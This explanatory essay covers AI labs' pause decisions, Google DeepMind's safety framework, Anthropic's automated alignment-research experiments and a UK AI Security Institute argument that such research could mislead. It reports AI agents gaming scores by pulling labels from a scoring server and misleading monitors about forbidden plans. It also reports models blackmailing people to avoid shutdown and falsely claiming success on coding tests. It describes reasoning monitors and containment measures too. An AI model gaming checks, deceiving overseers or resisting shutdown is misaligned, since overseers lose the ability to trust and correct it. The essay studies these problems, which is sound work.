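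Anthropic did slow down alone a month later, but only briefly. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company was delaying its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), he attributed the decision to a wish for a higher standard of safety, not to any particular incident. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) instead describes a delayed release, and Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. The difference matters because a company that only postpones a release can keep using the stronger model to speed up its own research.

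Amodei called six weeks substantial when leads are so short, and said American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, the delay would use up about half that lead. Anthropic could still do safety research, though, and Amodei said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment. A year-long pause would be much harder to reconcile with staying at the frontier, and a six-week delay doesn't show how Anthropic would behave if it needed to pause for a year.

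Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits of AI are great. He also thinks people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. None of these reasons depends on automated alignment researchers. He wants the law to set speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and to block developers from training or deploying models beyond certain thresholds unless safety has improved to match. In effect, governments would impose on every developer a condition much like the one Anthropic removed from its own policy.

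This is consistent with the argument from competitors, since a law would bind Anthropic's American rivals too. Anthropic also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*, 2026). Until such a law exists, the company decides for itself how long to wait. Amodei says he will extend the delay if safety and security have not progressed enough by January. Anthropic will then have to weigh that progress against what its rivals have done by then.

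## Google DeepMind's dispute with the description of its plan

Critics often say that every AI company plans to have AI do its "alignment homework". OpenAI and Anthropic do expect AI to do much of their alignment research, but Rohin Shah, who leads alignment and safety work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) at Google DeepMind, disputes that the description fits his company. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that is at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks.

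In an online comment, Shah wrote that he thinks of AI-driven alignment research much as he thinks of hiring. There is a lot of work to do, and more workers can do more of it. He wants them to be as competent as possible, including more competent than he is. Managers have to guard against new employees being disruptive or producing work that looks good only because the manager is bad at judging it. Shah accepts that these risks are more severe with AI but says this does not change his overall view. He thinks it would be very misleading to describe his safety plan as hiring people and having them do the work, and he objects to the "homework" description for the same reason.

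The comparison is Shah's own. He told 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him for its podcast, that his opinions were "mine alone" and did not represent Google or Google DeepMind. His claim about the company's plans is easier to check because he bases it on a company paper he helped write.

### AI assistance in the 2025 paper

*An approach to technical AGI safety and security*, which has about 30 authors and runs to more than 100 pages, proposes two lines of defence against misaligned AI. The first is to build an aligned model, partly through *amplified oversight*, which is much the same as the AI-assisted scalable oversight that OpenAI's Superalignment team planned. The second is to limit the harm a misaligned model could do by monitoring it and restricting its access to the company's systems.

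Shah could not recall any discussion of AI-driven alignment research in the paper's chapter on misalignment. The paper mentions it among its background assumptions, where it suggests that if AI greatly speeds up capabilities research, AI-driven safety research could speed up to match. Shah doesn't think such an assumption amounts to a plan.

He is right about the emphasis, but a lot depends on the assumption that safety research will speed up too. If capabilities research became ten times as fast and safety research did not, the company's safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to prepare for each new system. Shah told 80,000 Hours that the natural response to such a speed-up is to apply the same AI labour to safety. He expects most alignment research to consist of finding out what is wrong, forecasting perhaps a year ahead, and fixing the problems with fairly normal machine learning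 experiments. This is so similar to capabilities research that AI that speeds up one should also be able to speed up the other, as long as the company is willing to devote the computing power to it. He therefore sees little need to prepare for automated alignment research now.

Shah and OpenAI expect AI to do similar work eventually, but Shah would not organise today's research around it. His condition about computing power is demanding, since OpenAI apparently never gave its Superalignment team the share it had promised.

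One of the company's results shows how a research programme can use AI help without waiting for an automated researcher. An AI that has to write tests and then write code that passes them can cheat by writing easy tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards both steps when the code passes, so the AI may learn to cheat. Google DeepMind's researchers instead rewarded each step separately, according to how useful an overseer judged it would be later on. The AI then gains nothing from writing easy tests, even if the overseer would never have noticed the trick. However, the AI may also give up brilliant moves that the overseer cannot appreciate. Better AI assistance for the overseer would gradually reduce this problem, but human researchers have already shown that the method can work on existing models.

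### Would the company lean on AI anyway?

One commenter accepted that the plan was for AI to help with alignment research alongside people, but thought it more reasonable to worry that developers would by default rely heavily on AI to do the work. In the commenter's view, developers, including Google DeepMind, do not seem to have a plan that extends to really dangerous AI. The commenter feared that AI would produce convincing but faulty conceptual research, and that pressure for progress would make it very hard to be careful enough.

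Shah had anticipated a similar objection, that the plan is "effectively" to rely on AI to do alignment research because none of the methods in the paper could work on powerful AI. He answered that a claim about Google DeepMind's plan is about what the company believes, not what its critics believe. This is a good reason to describe the plan differently, but it does not address the prediction that the company will fall back on AI if its methods fail. Shah's response to that prediction is that the methods could go quite far, especially amplified oversight and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings).

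Another commenter asked Shah whether he had a plan for misaligned superintelligence. Shah replied that he did not think it made sense to have the kind of plan critics mean. His personal approach, which he said was not necessarily the company's, is to repeatedly forecast capabilities and risks for some time ahead and work out how to address them. He told 80,000 Hours that he usually looks between three months and five years ahead, and he thinks it would be "sheer hubris" to claim to have foreseen every problem. He accepts that safety methods must at some point transfer from AI that cannot take over to AI that can, but he considers that step much smaller than the gap between Gemini 3, Google's model at the time, and superintelligence.

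Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a less comforting version of the hiring comparison. He imagined a nonprofit whose new employee comes as ten thousand copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as anyone else. The founders eventually want to hand the organisation over to such employees. If they put some of these employees in charge of recruitment and chose badly, those employees may hire more like themselves until the founders lose control. He added that the Claude models of the time sometimes cheated on assignments or falsely said they had finished work.

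Shah replied that human employees do these things too and are better at not getting caught. He wrote that if these were the only problems with AI-driven alignment research, he would be optimistic enough to work on something else. He also agreed that the evidence so far should not reassure anyone much about scheming, because the models were not yet very capable. His point about human dishonesty is fair, but it does not really answer the recruitment example, because ten thousand copies of a model are likely to share the same faults, while people hired separately would have different ones and might report one another.

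### Research thresholds without a promise to halt

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the company's counterpart to the OpenAI and Anthropic rulebooks. Version 3.1, from April, was still the newest edition in late September, as Rijo noted in *Google raises security to level 2+* (2026). Google sets two critical thresholds for machine learning research:

- Acceleration: people have used the model to speed up AI development, and AI progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate as a result.
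- Automation: the model could do everything that any of Google's capabilities research teams does, without human help and at roughly comparable cost.

Google gives no figure for "substantially", whereas Anthropic's threshold requires progress to double. Shah expects the first AI able to automate AI research to be very expensive, perhaps more expensive than human researchers. Such a system would not reach Google's automation threshold until its cost fell, although it might reach the acceleration threshold before then. Anthropic's threshold, by contrast, covers systems that cost up to five times as much as the people they replace.

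Google does not promise to halt at either threshold. Before it releases a model that has reached one, or puts it to high-risk use inside the company, it must judge that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable. A safety case informs that decision. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explained in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company was extending safety case reviews to large internal deployments because these can be dangerous too. But Google says it requires these safeguards only for such uses, "not further development".

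To continue developing a model, Google must either protect its weights to a recommended level or otherwise judge its security adequate, for example because it matches the security of other models with similar capabilities. If Google could do neither, the model would fail the test for further development. This is the closest the company comes to promising a halt, and it does not say what would happen next. For the automation threshold, Google recommends "exceptional security" but emphasises that the whole field must adopt it. It also warns that someone with a model at this threshold and enough computing power could quickly reach much more dangerous capabilities, possibly with catastrophic results.

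In the test with three capability levels, Google therefore has research thresholds but no clear T, the point at which a pledge requires a halt. Google restricts the use of a model more than the training of its successor. It counts "automating ML R&D" as a high-risk internal use and makes no exception for alignment research. On a literal reading, Google might need a safety case before letting the model do alignment research at scale, but not before training a more capable one. A company that wanted to pause and catch up on alignment would need nearly the opposite rule. Google's rule still has a sensible purpose, because a misaligned model can do more harm inside the company, where it may have many permissions, than outside it.

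Shah does not expect people to need the automated researcher to write the safety case. If they did, the requirement for one would be circular. He thinks Google DeepMind will probably argue in the medium term that Gemini is safe to use internally because the company could contain it even if it were misaligned. Each AI agent would have its own identity and only a few permissions. It would have to justify in writing any additional permission it requested, and a monitor would read its reasoning and pass suspicious cases to people. Human staff can build and test all of this with ordinary engineering.

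The argument relies on models continuing to reason in readable text. Shah's median guess was that monitoring this text would stay useful for about four or five years. Current models can take only a limited number of reasoning steps in a row before they have to write something down, and they first learn to reason from human language. Pachocki has since reported that this monitoring is already becoming less reliable at OpenAI, so Google may have less time than Shah thought to develop other safeguards.

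Google seems to think that research automation is still at an early stage. In its October *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some parts of the work were becoming automated with people still involved. A month later, Anthropic said that it had met its own threshold. Google had held Argon back from the public over safety concerns on 30 September, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On 13 October, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. The 13-day delay is consistent with rules that mainly govern how Google uses and releases its models, and it may not have slowed research at all.

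Shah defends the lack of firm promises. He told 80,000 Hours that researchers used to favour training models on more alignment papers so that the models could help with alignment. Many, he said, would now rather remove those papers, partly so that a misaligned model does not learn about the safeguards against it, so a company that had promised to include them would have committed itself to a mistake. He also thinks companies abandon promises that become inconvenient. He gave Anthropic's weakening of its early policy as an example, and said this before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. He trusts Google's statements more because the company is "very paranoid about commitments".

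Anthropic's later decision supports his prediction. However, a company that has promised very little can easily keep its word, and outsiders then have no agreed point at which to object. Shah would prefer outside auditors with good access to the company, who could use their judgement as the evidence changed. Google has not committed to that either. It involves outsiders "where required or appropriate", and an independent review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, concludes that the company still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

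### What the hiring comparison does to the case against pausing

The argument against pausing assumes that a company which stops too early will miss the AI it needs for alignment research. If AI helps as additional employees would, the company does not have to reach any particular capability first. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a team of 50 alignment researchers does the work of 100 with today's AI and would do the work of 150 with the next model. If the company delays that model for a year, the team does 50 fewer researcher-years of work that year, but it completes 100 researcher-years before the more dangerous system exists. On these numbers, the pause is a disadvantage only if the company wants the work done by a fixed date, perhaps because a rival will build the dangerous system anyway.

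Shah told 80,000 Hours that he does not prioritise a pause because a global pause would require more people to agree that AI is likely to take over the world. He thinks a takeover is plausible but unlikely, and would rather gather evidence on whether each next step is safe. At the time, he thought the next step was safe. He can therefore oppose a pause now without believing that only an automated researcher can solve alignment, and evidence of danger could change his mind.

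The conflict returns if the hardest problems need AI that has important ideas of its own. Shah distinguishes this from AI that is merely a better tool, and he thinks even a superhuman coder would mostly be a tool. He argues that researchers' tools have long been improving, but new ideas have also become harder to find, so progress has stayed roughly steady. AI that can generate ideas is more like a growing population of researchers. Its discoveries can pay for more AI researchers, who make further discoveries, so progress can keep accelerating.

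A company that paused while its AI was still a tool would keep the help it already had, but would give up an AI colleague with better ideas than its own staff. That colleague might be what alignment researchers most need, but Shah also expects it to set off an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI-driven progress. He thinks the explosion would probably take years to develop. He also helped combine many benchmarks into a single measure, on which AI progress looked steady. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which suggests that AI may become such a colleague sooner than he expected.

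Shah's claim that alignment and capabilities research are similar partly supports a pause. If the same AI can do both, a company could stop using it for capabilities research and assign it to alignment, though the company would still have to judge the results. A third commenter in the online discussion thought people could avoid handing over all alignment research only if today's methods keep working however capable AI becomes, or if people can keep up well enough to help develop new ones. The commenter doubted both and asked whether Shah was counting on somebody to slow the explosion dramatically. If today's methods do fail, a slowdown may be the only way for people to keep actually managing the research.

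Shah has said that if the company finds it is unprepared for the problems ahead, its options include "possibly slowing down, or pausing development". In the forum discussion *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, one reader took this to mean that he would support a pause if he saw imminent danger. But his team only advises, so Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, could overrule its recommendation to halt.

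## Anthropic's experiments with AI systems that do alignment research

The case against pausing depends partly on the claim that today's AI cannot yet do the alignment research that developers need. Two Anthropic experiments from 2026 test this claim. In both, Claude models proposed ways to make other models safer or easier to supervise, tried them out and improved them with little human help. Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 did most of the work, and both were below Anthropic's threshold for AI research automation, according to the company's February assessment of Opus 4.6 and its May *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8. In July, Anthropic judged that even the newer Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers. If the experiments produced useful alignment research, then A is below T for at least that kind of work.

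### Weak teachers and strong students

In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had Claude agents work on a small-scale version of the problem of how people can supervise AI that is more capable than they are. A weak model stood in for the people and a stronger one for the advanced AI. The weak model labelled training examples and made many mistakes. The agents had to train the strong model on these labels so that it did nearly as well as if it had learned from correct ones. The strong model's main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

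The measure of success was the *performance gap recovered*. Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong model would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels. If the strong model reaches 75% after training on the weak teacher's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points in the gap, for a score of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best score was 0.23. Nine copies of Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 hours of agent time at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, shared its findings on a forum and sent its predictions to a server that returned a score. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point. Agents without these starting points soon settled on similar ideas, though they still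 scored almost three times as high as the two researchers. The agents did worse when they were given a fixed workflow.

Some of the methods were simple. One agent scored 0.68 just by training the strong model first on the half of the examples the weak teacher was most confident about, and then on all of them.

The 0.97 probably overstates how well the agents did, because they could submit as many predictions as they liked and so tune their methods to the test. The methods' results on other tasks are better evidence. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, according to Anthropic's summary of the experiment, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on coding worse.

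When Wen and colleagues tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect that their way of reading the strong model's preferences was too crude. In its summary, Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe it as one that had scored 0.78 on the original task, so the best method may never have been tested at full scale.

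The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. One agent working on mathematics noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Agents working on coding ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others retrained a model from many random starting points and kept the version that scored highest. Some extracted correct labels from the server by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. Anthropic found and disqualified these entries. Limiting the number of submissions helped only when agents were allowed around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

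Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to this problem would let people train agents on research that has no score. The failure on Sonnet 4 leaves that untested, but the experiment shows that cheap agents can search for solutions to a well-defined problem much faster than two people can.

### Ten alignment failures

The second experiment was closer to the everyday work of an alignment team. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents train small open models to stop misbehaving in ten ways, one at a time. The work went as follows:

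1. Four AI "librarians" search the literature and write a shared survey of known methods.
2. Five automated researchers, all running on Opus 4.8, read the survey and the results so far. Each chooses a method to try.
3. The agent writes up the method as a short paper before it has any results. A monitor reads the code and rejects any method that uses benchmark data or copies the behaviour of a stronger model.
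4. The agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks and checks that its general abilities have not collapsed.
6. The score goes on a shared leaderboard and the agent starts again, for up to 48 hours or until scores stop improving.

The score is the *safety headroom closed*, which is how far training moves the model from its original score towards a perfect one. Each benchmark has a maximum of 1, so the formula is:

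headroom closed = (score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

A model that improves from 0.40 to 0.85 has gained 0.45 of a possible 0.60, or 75%. The researchers combined these percentages across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. If a method achieved 90% of the possible gain on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average would be 63%, but the geometric mean would be 43%. A method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero.

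The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the headroom:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
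| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
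| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For each failure, the researchers kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The top method beat the untrained model on all ten. Methods also kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The researchers also tested the models with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and another judges the response. The trained models did better than the originals on almost every failure. But when agents worked towards only one benchmark, their gains did not carry over to new tests.

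The larger models in these tests had at most 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. In separate week-long runs, agents also reduced all ten failures together in models of 32 and 72 billion parameters.

Along with the improvements, all ten winning methods lowered the model's score on a test of following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. The check on general abilities used so few questions that it could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Anthropic reported that the methods did not degrade capabilities. Chen and colleagues are more cautious in an appendix, where they explain that the check can rule out a collapse but cannot show that nothing changed.

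### Deception from start to finish

The target model for deception was Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. When asked directly, it correctly answers that the capital of Australia is Canberra. It may give a wrong answer if a user offers a tip for an answer they would prefer, or asks it to continue a document that gives the capital as Sydney. The benchmarks compare what a model states under this kind of pressure with what it otherwise appears to believe.

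The agents tried 163 methods. The best one trained the model on its own honest answers, so that it would give the same answer with or without pressure. This risked teaching the model to contradict anything a user added. The agent therefore built pairs of examples that differed only in whether the added statement was true, and trained the model to correct the false statements and accept the true ones. Other examples taught it to keep following harmless formatting requests.

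This search closed 82% of the headroom. The chosen method also reduced deception on the hidden benchmark, which gives models different reasons to lie, and in a Gemma model 4.5 times as large.

Six of the human proposals were about deception. The best of them reached a safety score of 68%, which the agents passed after 9.7 hours. Like the agents' method, that proposal trained the model towards its own honest answers. The agents therefore seem to have won more because they could test and refine their idea, which the people could not do, than because the idea was new.

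Anthropic's announcement makes a more dramatic comparison, between 85% for Claude and 20% for people. But the 85% is an average of the best results from several runs, while the 20% is an average of all six human ideas.

Twenty-eight researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had one attempt while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150. But the agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 an hour for the researchers, so a company can afford to let agents try many ideas that fail.

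Starting the agents with a researcher's idea did not help either. Thirty such runs did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own ideas. The agents still relied heavily on published human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one known technique, and removing the literature survey reduced the headroom closed from 29% to 21% in a single trial.

Monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of the 39, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the reported methods came from these attempts. Anthropic believes it caught most of the cheating because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal an intention to cheat in its written reasoning, and warns that future models might not.

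### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

A smaller trial with Anthropic's own models bears most directly on a pause. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had received some alignment training but lacked most of what Anthropic normally gives a model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

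This is a small-scale test of Leike's 2022 proposal to have AI help align more capable AI. A company that stopped training stronger systems could still use its existing models for this work, and could work on a new model's faults before developing it further.

However, the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on a broad capability index. Sonnet 5 also tried to improve results on the same kind of Petri audit that produced the final score. The researchers measured only the ten failures and did not test whether the improvements would last through extended reinforcement learning on other tasks.

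Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to failures that people already understand well and can measure. Some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Others may appear only when an agent works for days, so each experiment would take much longer than 30 minutes. The researchers therefore worry that automated alignment research could progress more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

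### Leike's optimism and the case for doubt

Leike, one of the researchers on the weak-to-strong experiment, had explained in January why he was more hopeful about alignment than ever. In early 2025 he had been nervous enough to write an internal memo. Reinforcement learning was producing models that cheated on tests and lied, and most models would blackmail people in experiments to prevent a shutdown. He reports in *Alignment is not solved* that by November, Anthropic's newest model scored much better in automated audits than those from May. A modest amount of targeted training had cut what he calls agentic misalignment to "essentially 0".

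He still wants people to build an automated researcher about as good as themselves and leave the alignment of superintelligence to it. He argues that they should be able to check its work because it is in their own field. He concedes that today's alignment work is on "easy mode", since people can still understand what models produce, and that automated alignment research as a whole is hard to check. But he thinks researchers have found ways to measure progress on many parts of it, such as the performance gap recovered and automated audits. The two experiments used these measures, and their results largely support his view on problems where progress can be measured.

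Leike also expects the automated researcher to emerge through many small improvements to existing models. Like Shah's comparison with hiring, this weakens the argument against pausing, because a company that pauses still has whatever help its current models provide.

In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026), David Demitri Africa is sceptical about how much such help is worth. Writing in March, he expected AI to take over nearly all well-specified experiments within 6 to 12 months. But he thinks alignment research mainly lacks people who can turn a vague worry into a precise question and judge which questions matter. He expected AI to roughly double the speed of turning worries into precise questions, with no larger change for 18 months. In both experiments, people had done this part before the agents began. Someone had already decided what counts as deception and built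 a way to measure it.

A commenter on Leike's post doubts that people can separate the two kinds of work. An agent that writes research code makes dozens of small judgements, such as what to plot or which patterns to mention. People can't check them all, and copies of one model may all make the same mistake.

Some evidence suggests that the agents need checking. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control untrusted AI, describes models that oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on harder tasks. Anthropic's own examples of how Opus 4.8 falls short of human researchers include fabrication, ignoring corrections and skipping easy checks. A low benchmark score can expose an oversold method. Chen and colleagues chose measurable problems partly because Bowkis and colleagues had warned that people may miss such errors in research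 that is hard to check.

Models also seem to be poor judges of which alignment research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. It used 92 pairs for which a researcher had a strong preference after discussing the proposals with a colleague. Other researchers agreed with these preferences about 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Most other models, including Opus 5, did about as well as chance.

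The test is small, with a margin of error of about ten points for each model. The researchers themselves agreed only 53% of the time before discussion and filtering, which suggests that people would struggle to write a scoring rule for this part of the work. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

### The same skills serve capabilities research

Very little in the August experiment is specific to alignment. The scoring program already tests mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following, to reject methods that damage these abilities too much. If a company made those scores the target, the agents could use the same loop for capabilities research. A solution to the weak-to-strong problem, meaning a method for learning from bad labels, could also help a company train more capable models where good labels are scarce.

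*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments and learn from the results, the skill that both kinds of research need most in such a loop. Its eight tasks are mostly capabilities work, such as selecting data to train a language model, but they include making models resist adversarial prompts. The model designs the experiments and a fixed coding agent carries them out, so programming skill does not affect the comparison. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one GPU. A model that needs 20 hours to match the best human expert's 40-hour result is twice as efficient.

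Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about one thirtieth of the cost. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, up from every 14 months before that. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, and its score is an average over the other seven. This average does not show whether models are as good at alignment research as they are at capabilities research.

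The results suggest that alignment might lag on hard-to-check problems, where researchers often have no scoring rule. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule from Opus 5 on four tasks, its efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times that of the experts, who had been able to see the rule. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop.

Models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. A capabilities team that makes this mistake will probably find out when its next model performs worse than expected, but an alignment team might keep believing that a model is safer than it is.

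Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model submissions and found no truly new method in any of them. The human experts did not invent one either, so the result is weak evidence about whether the models or the experts would make a conceptual breakthrough with more time.

The rapid improvement could be a reason not to pause. If the speed at which models match a given result keeps doubling every three months, a company that pauses for six months gives up a fourfold gain in speed. But the quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, and on that trend six months of progress would improve quality by about a third. Many alignment experiments are also cheap enough that a company could make up for some inefficiency by running more of them.

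A company could also get more out of its existing models. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5 keep thinking while its experiments ran, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38% and its cost by 53%, although the uncertainty range includes no efficiency gain. A company that doesn't pause would get better agents for alignment research, but its capabilities researchers would get them too, and would have clearer scores to work towards than its alignment researchers.

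## The UK AI Security Institute's case that automated alignment could mislead

Anthropic's experiments used a program to score whether a method had worked, but no program can determine whether a new AI system is safe enough to build. A company that has paused must make that judgment before it can resume. In May 2026, four researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a British government research body, argued that relying on automated research could lead to a badly wrong answer without anybody noticing.

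Bowkis and colleagues describe AI development as a sequence of agents, in which copies of each agent work with people to make the next one safe. This work ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. A safety case is one way to present such an estimate. If the probability is high enough, the company deploys the next agent, which helps to assess its successor. People hand over more of the work each time.

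Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with alignment research that looks convincing and survives review but is wrong, so that a company ends its pause in good faith and builds a misaligned system. They set aside the case where the agent doing the research is already scheming and may sabotage the work. They also set aside the case where nobody finds a way to align the next agent, since the company then knows this and can stay paused.

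### Why alignment research is hard to check

Some tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success. Others lack clear criteria, but people still judge them reliably. For example, almost everybody can tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly how to tell. On a third kind, hard-to-check tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong. Random mistakes tend to cancel out with enough reviewers, but reviewers who share a bias will agree on a wrong answer.

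A safety assessment involves at least two tasks of this kind. The first is judging how much test results reveal about the AI's behavior in the situations that matter. Developers cannot give a powerful AI a real chance to cause a catastrophe to see whether it would, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests, the model's internal activity, or weaker models they have trained to misbehave. The second task is combining many such results into a single estimate of risk.

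Routine work also involves smaller judgements, such as which bad behaviours to test for. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make the most important judgements at first and agents to take them over later, until people are like a funding body reading reports from its grant holders.

Charlie Griffin, who contributed to the paper, argues that direct feedback is harder to get safely in alignment research than in capabilities research. A drug trial gives direct information but may kill the patient, while a test in a petri dish is safe but may mislead. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, imagines a company training an AI to make money. The AI can start with a virtual trading account, move on to a real one and finally try to raise the value of a business. The feedback becomes more direct and the financial and legal risks grow, but the company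 can survive its mistakes. An idea for improving AI is also hard to judge in isolation, but researchers eventually see whether it raises benchmark scores. Alignment researchers, however, cannot build a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and then correct the training.

Scientists have often been wrong about such things for long periods. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether. They gave up the idea after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. They could correct the mistake because they could keep testing and revising their ideas. Irving, one of the four authors, told 80,000 Hours in June that alignment researchers do learn from current models, so they get more than one try. But superintelligence may behave differently, and researchers would have to understand the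 difference in advance.

### Errors that reviewers are likely to miss

Human researchers also make mistakes on hard-to-check tasks, so Bowkis and colleagues have to explain why automation would make the problem worse. Their most persuasive reason is that training on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss.

Irving compares training an agent to satisfy a fallible reviewer with training a program to beat only one weak opponent at the board game Go. The program learns tricks that exploit that opponent and then loses badly to a strong player. The agent could likewise become worse at research.

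Agents also make mistakes that people would not, and reviewers may not think to look for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal the test to the model taking it. A reviewer could catch that, but models can also tell from subtle clues who wrote a text, so the agent's writing style might reveal the test too, and a human reviewer would probably not check for that.

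More capable agents may rely on arguments that people cannot follow. They will also produce far more research, which puts reviewers under pressure to read quickly. Agents may eventually invent the measures of success that other agents work towards, and a flaw in one measure would then affect all the research based on it.

There is less evidence for this part of the argument. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports on coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These results show that models can misrepresent their work when they can't complete a task, but the figures include only cases the developers caught. Nobody has yet shown that reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in comparable human research. Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments that would help to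 find out whether they do.

### When many studies share one error

Even if every study is sound, a company can draw the wrong conclusion from the studies as a whole. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is not scheming. Together the papers look very reassuring, but they might all assume the same theory of why models behave as they do, and all ten would lose their value if that theory were wrong.

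An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that a company runs five checks on a new model, and each would miss a dangerous flaw 20% of the time. If the checks are independent, the chance that all five miss it is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032, or about 0.03%

Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the checks share a blind spot, in which case all five miss the flaw. Otherwise they are independent, as before. The chance that all five miss it becomes:

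0.05 + (0.95 × 0.00032) ≈ 0.0503, or about 5%

A company that assumed the checks were independent would think a flawed model had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of passing, when the real chance was 1 in 20. It would have little warning, because each check's own miss rate would be only slightly higher, at 24% instead of 20%. Even with a hundred checks of the same kind, the combined miss rate would still be 5%, because the blind spot accounts for almost all of it. But one additional check without the blind spot, which also misses the flaw 20% of the time, would cut the rate to about 1%.

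Automated researchers can come to share a blind spot in many ways. They may be copies of one model, or different models that learned from the same data or the same scoring system. Their human reviewers share biases, and their studies may share methods and assumptions. Some of these links are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique, but a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them seem to. Links can also appear suddenly. If a new agent learned to manipulate its own training, every study that had assumed it could not would fail at the same time.

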